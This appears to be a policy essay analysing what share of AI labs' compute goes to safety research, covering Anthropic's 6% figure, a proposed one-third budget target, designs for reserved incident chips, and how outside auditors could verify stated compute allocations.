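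Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports for Reuters that it is safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes 6% to 12% of computing resources going to "safety monitoring".

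The Reuters version is very likely right. Infobae, Mint, The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all interpreted the figure the same way, while EconoTimes was alone in its version, which appeared more than five weeks after Anthropic's post. Bloomberg's description is also hard to reconcile with the work Infobae lists, which is mostly research.

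If the Reuters version is right, the two figures together show that safety work relied on AI more than other research did. Let a be the AI-driven fraction of all research compute. AI-driven safety work then takes 0.12a of the total, and all safety work takes 0.06, so the AI-driven fraction of safety work is

0.12a / 0.06 = 2a.

Measured by compute, safety work was therefore twice as AI-driven as Anthropic's research as a whole. This also means that a can't be more than a half.

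When work advances safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability work, which makes its estimates of safety's share of compute conservative. Suppose 100 units of research compute include 6 for work that is mainly about safety and 20 for work that serves both purposes equally, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions better. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, but would be 26% if the shared work were counted as safety.

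Tom's Hardware estimates that research, training and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If safety research took 6% of that, as it did in the week in July, it accounted for about 4% of the whole bill, or some $360 million. That week may not have been typical, since a large training run can lower the safety share for weeks even if safety researchers have as many chips as before.

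The 6% also can't be compared with OpenAI's 20% for monitoring, because the 6% is a share of research compute and the 20% is added on top of the inference that OpenAI monitors. A company could use a lot of compute for monitoring and little for safety research, or the reverse.

### Should a third of the budget go to safety?

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, calls on large technology companies and public funders to put a much larger share, at least a third of their AI research and development budgets, into safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied this to compute alone, its spending on safety compute would have to rise more than fivefold, from about $360 million to $2 billion in six months.

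The proposal covers budgets, which include salaries as well as compute, so a company could meet it with a large safety staff and far less than a third of its compute. This addresses one objection, that safety research often depends more on people than on chips. According to Business Today, Anthropic makes the same point about its own figure and adds that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety.

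Extra spending may also not produce good research quickly. If safety researchers suddenly had five times as much compute, they would soon exhaust their best ideas and turn to much weaker ones. This is a reason to increase the share over several years. The objection is weaker than it was in 2024, because agents can now run many experiments with little human help, as Anthropic's nine agents did on a safety problem for about $18,000.

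Relabeling is a more serious problem. If a third of the budget must go to safety, managers will look for a safety purpose in projects they already wanted. In the example of 100 units, the company that reports 26% needs 7 or 8 more units to reach a third, but under Anthropic's counting rule it needs 27. The counting rule therefore matters as much as the percentage. A fixed percentage also ignores differences in risk between companies, since a developer of small translation models needs less safety work than OpenAI.

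A simple fraction has the advantage of not depending on a company's own estimate of the value of safety research, which is likely to be too low. A third is easier to defend as a target for total spending than as a rule for allocating chips.

### Dedicated chips, shares and loans

A company can hold a reserve as a separate set of chips, a guaranteed share of a cluster's time, or chips that it lends out and takes back when safety work needs them.

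| Design | Time to get chips | When safety work is quiet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated chips | immediate | chips sit idle | hard to enlarge when needs grow |
| Guaranteed share | depends on other jobs | others use the time | the company may deliver the share too late |
| Reserve lent out | minutes | borrowers use the chips | borrowers resist giving chips back |

A guaranteed share of GPU time suits safety research because delaying an experiment by a few days usually does little harm. However, the period over which the company measures the share is important. A company that guarantees 5% of a year's GPU time could deliver nothing until October and 20% from then on, which would be useless to a team that needed results in the spring. Projects on Ai2's scheduler received 98% of their promised GPU time over a month, which shows that a company can deliver such shares quite accurately.

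The company could lend out its reserved chips and still have them back in time for most incidents. If borrowers get five minutes' notice to save their work and investigators need another two minutes to load a model, the chips are ready in seven minutes, well within OpenAI's 30-minute limit. Runway's teams already lend and reclaim GPUs in this way.

The scheduler should take the chips back automatically, because investigators who must first persuade a borrower's manager are in the same position as the Superalignment team when it asked for flex compute. Only jobs that save checkpoints and can stop at short notice should run on borrowed chips. A company would still need a few dedicated chips for incidents that might involve the scheduler itself.

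Lending also answers much of the objection that idle chips waste money. At October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour, 200 H100s cost about $4.8 million a year. If investigators use them 10% of the time, the idle hours cost $4.3 million. Spot capacity on recent GPUs costs about 46% less than uninterrupted capacity, which suggests that interruptible hours are worth roughly 54% of the full price. Lending would then recover $2.3 million, reducing the reserve's net cost to about $2.5 million a year.

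By speeding up investigations, the reserve could easily pay for itself. Each day that 10,000 H100s sit idle during a pause costs about $660,000 in rent, so shortening such pauses by about four days a year in total would cover the reserve's cost. The saving would be smaller if the company moved the idle chips to other work, as OpenAI did with most of the GPUs it took from Astra.

Safety research has steadier needs, so this calculation doesn't justify keeping compute idle for it. If safety researchers regularly leave half of their share unused, the share may be too large, or they may have too few engineers to run their experiments.

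### Who could audit a stated share?

Compute is easier to check than most things about a laboratory's research, because chips draw power, fill buildings and appear on invoices. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs. However, few people outside the company know what the chips are used for.

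*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check how a company uses its compute. The company would log all its GPU-hours and record who ran each job, when, on which type of chip, and with which code and data. A monitoring job's entry would also identify the work it checked, so an auditor could calculate the monitoring overhead from the log. The company would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

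Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company didn't count as capability work. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen. If 20% of the compute used by all such projects went to ones that were really capability work, the chance of the sample including at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. At 5%, the chance would be 79%. The sample would expose relabeling only if the descriptions were honest and the reader could recognize capability work.

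Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capability work, much as Anthropic does. They prefer to overcount capability research because they want to limit it. They even suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if judging it proves too difficult. That would make a cap on capability research harder to evade, but would also make it impossible to tell how much compute safety research received.

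A cap on capability research is different from a reserve for safety, because the compute it frees can go to other uses. In a post, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate a cap with an imaginary company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51%, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

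Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to confirm that the visible compute follows the stated split and that the company isn't using hidden compute. A company could rent an undeclared cluster for capability research and still report a high safety share, backed by accurate records of the rest of its compute.

Small shares of compute are especially hard to verify. Dean and Larsen think a thorough audit could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the roughly 4% that Anthropic appears to spend on safety research. An audit with that margin of error could confirm a large cut in capability research but miss the end of an entire safety program.

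An incident reserve also needs its own line in the accounts. Dean and Larsen's category of idle compute includes spare machines and new racks that aren't yet in use, so an outsider couldn't tell an incident reserve from ordinary waste. If the company lent the reserve out, its hours would appear under the borrowers' work.

According to Globaia, the outside evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the company's quicker progress. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in would also monitor its compute allocation, but they would depend on the company for access. Dean and Larsen therefore want the reports to go through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers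 and later using financial disclosures.

Safety researchers can check how much compute they requested and didn't get, which a published percentage leaves out. DeepShare's measure of entitlement, Q = A/min(q, D), would capture this by dividing the compute a team receives (A) by its quota (q) or its demand (D), whichever is smaller. Suppose a safety team has a quota of 500 GPUs on a cluster of 10,000. If it needs 800 and receives 400, it has 4% of the cluster but only 80% of its entitlement. If it needs 300 and receives 300, it has only 3% of the cluster but all of its entitlement. A company that published Q beside the share would show whether it was honoring the reserve. The team could dispute a false figure, provided its members could speak to an auditor without risking their jobs or equity, which some of Fortune's sources feared losing.
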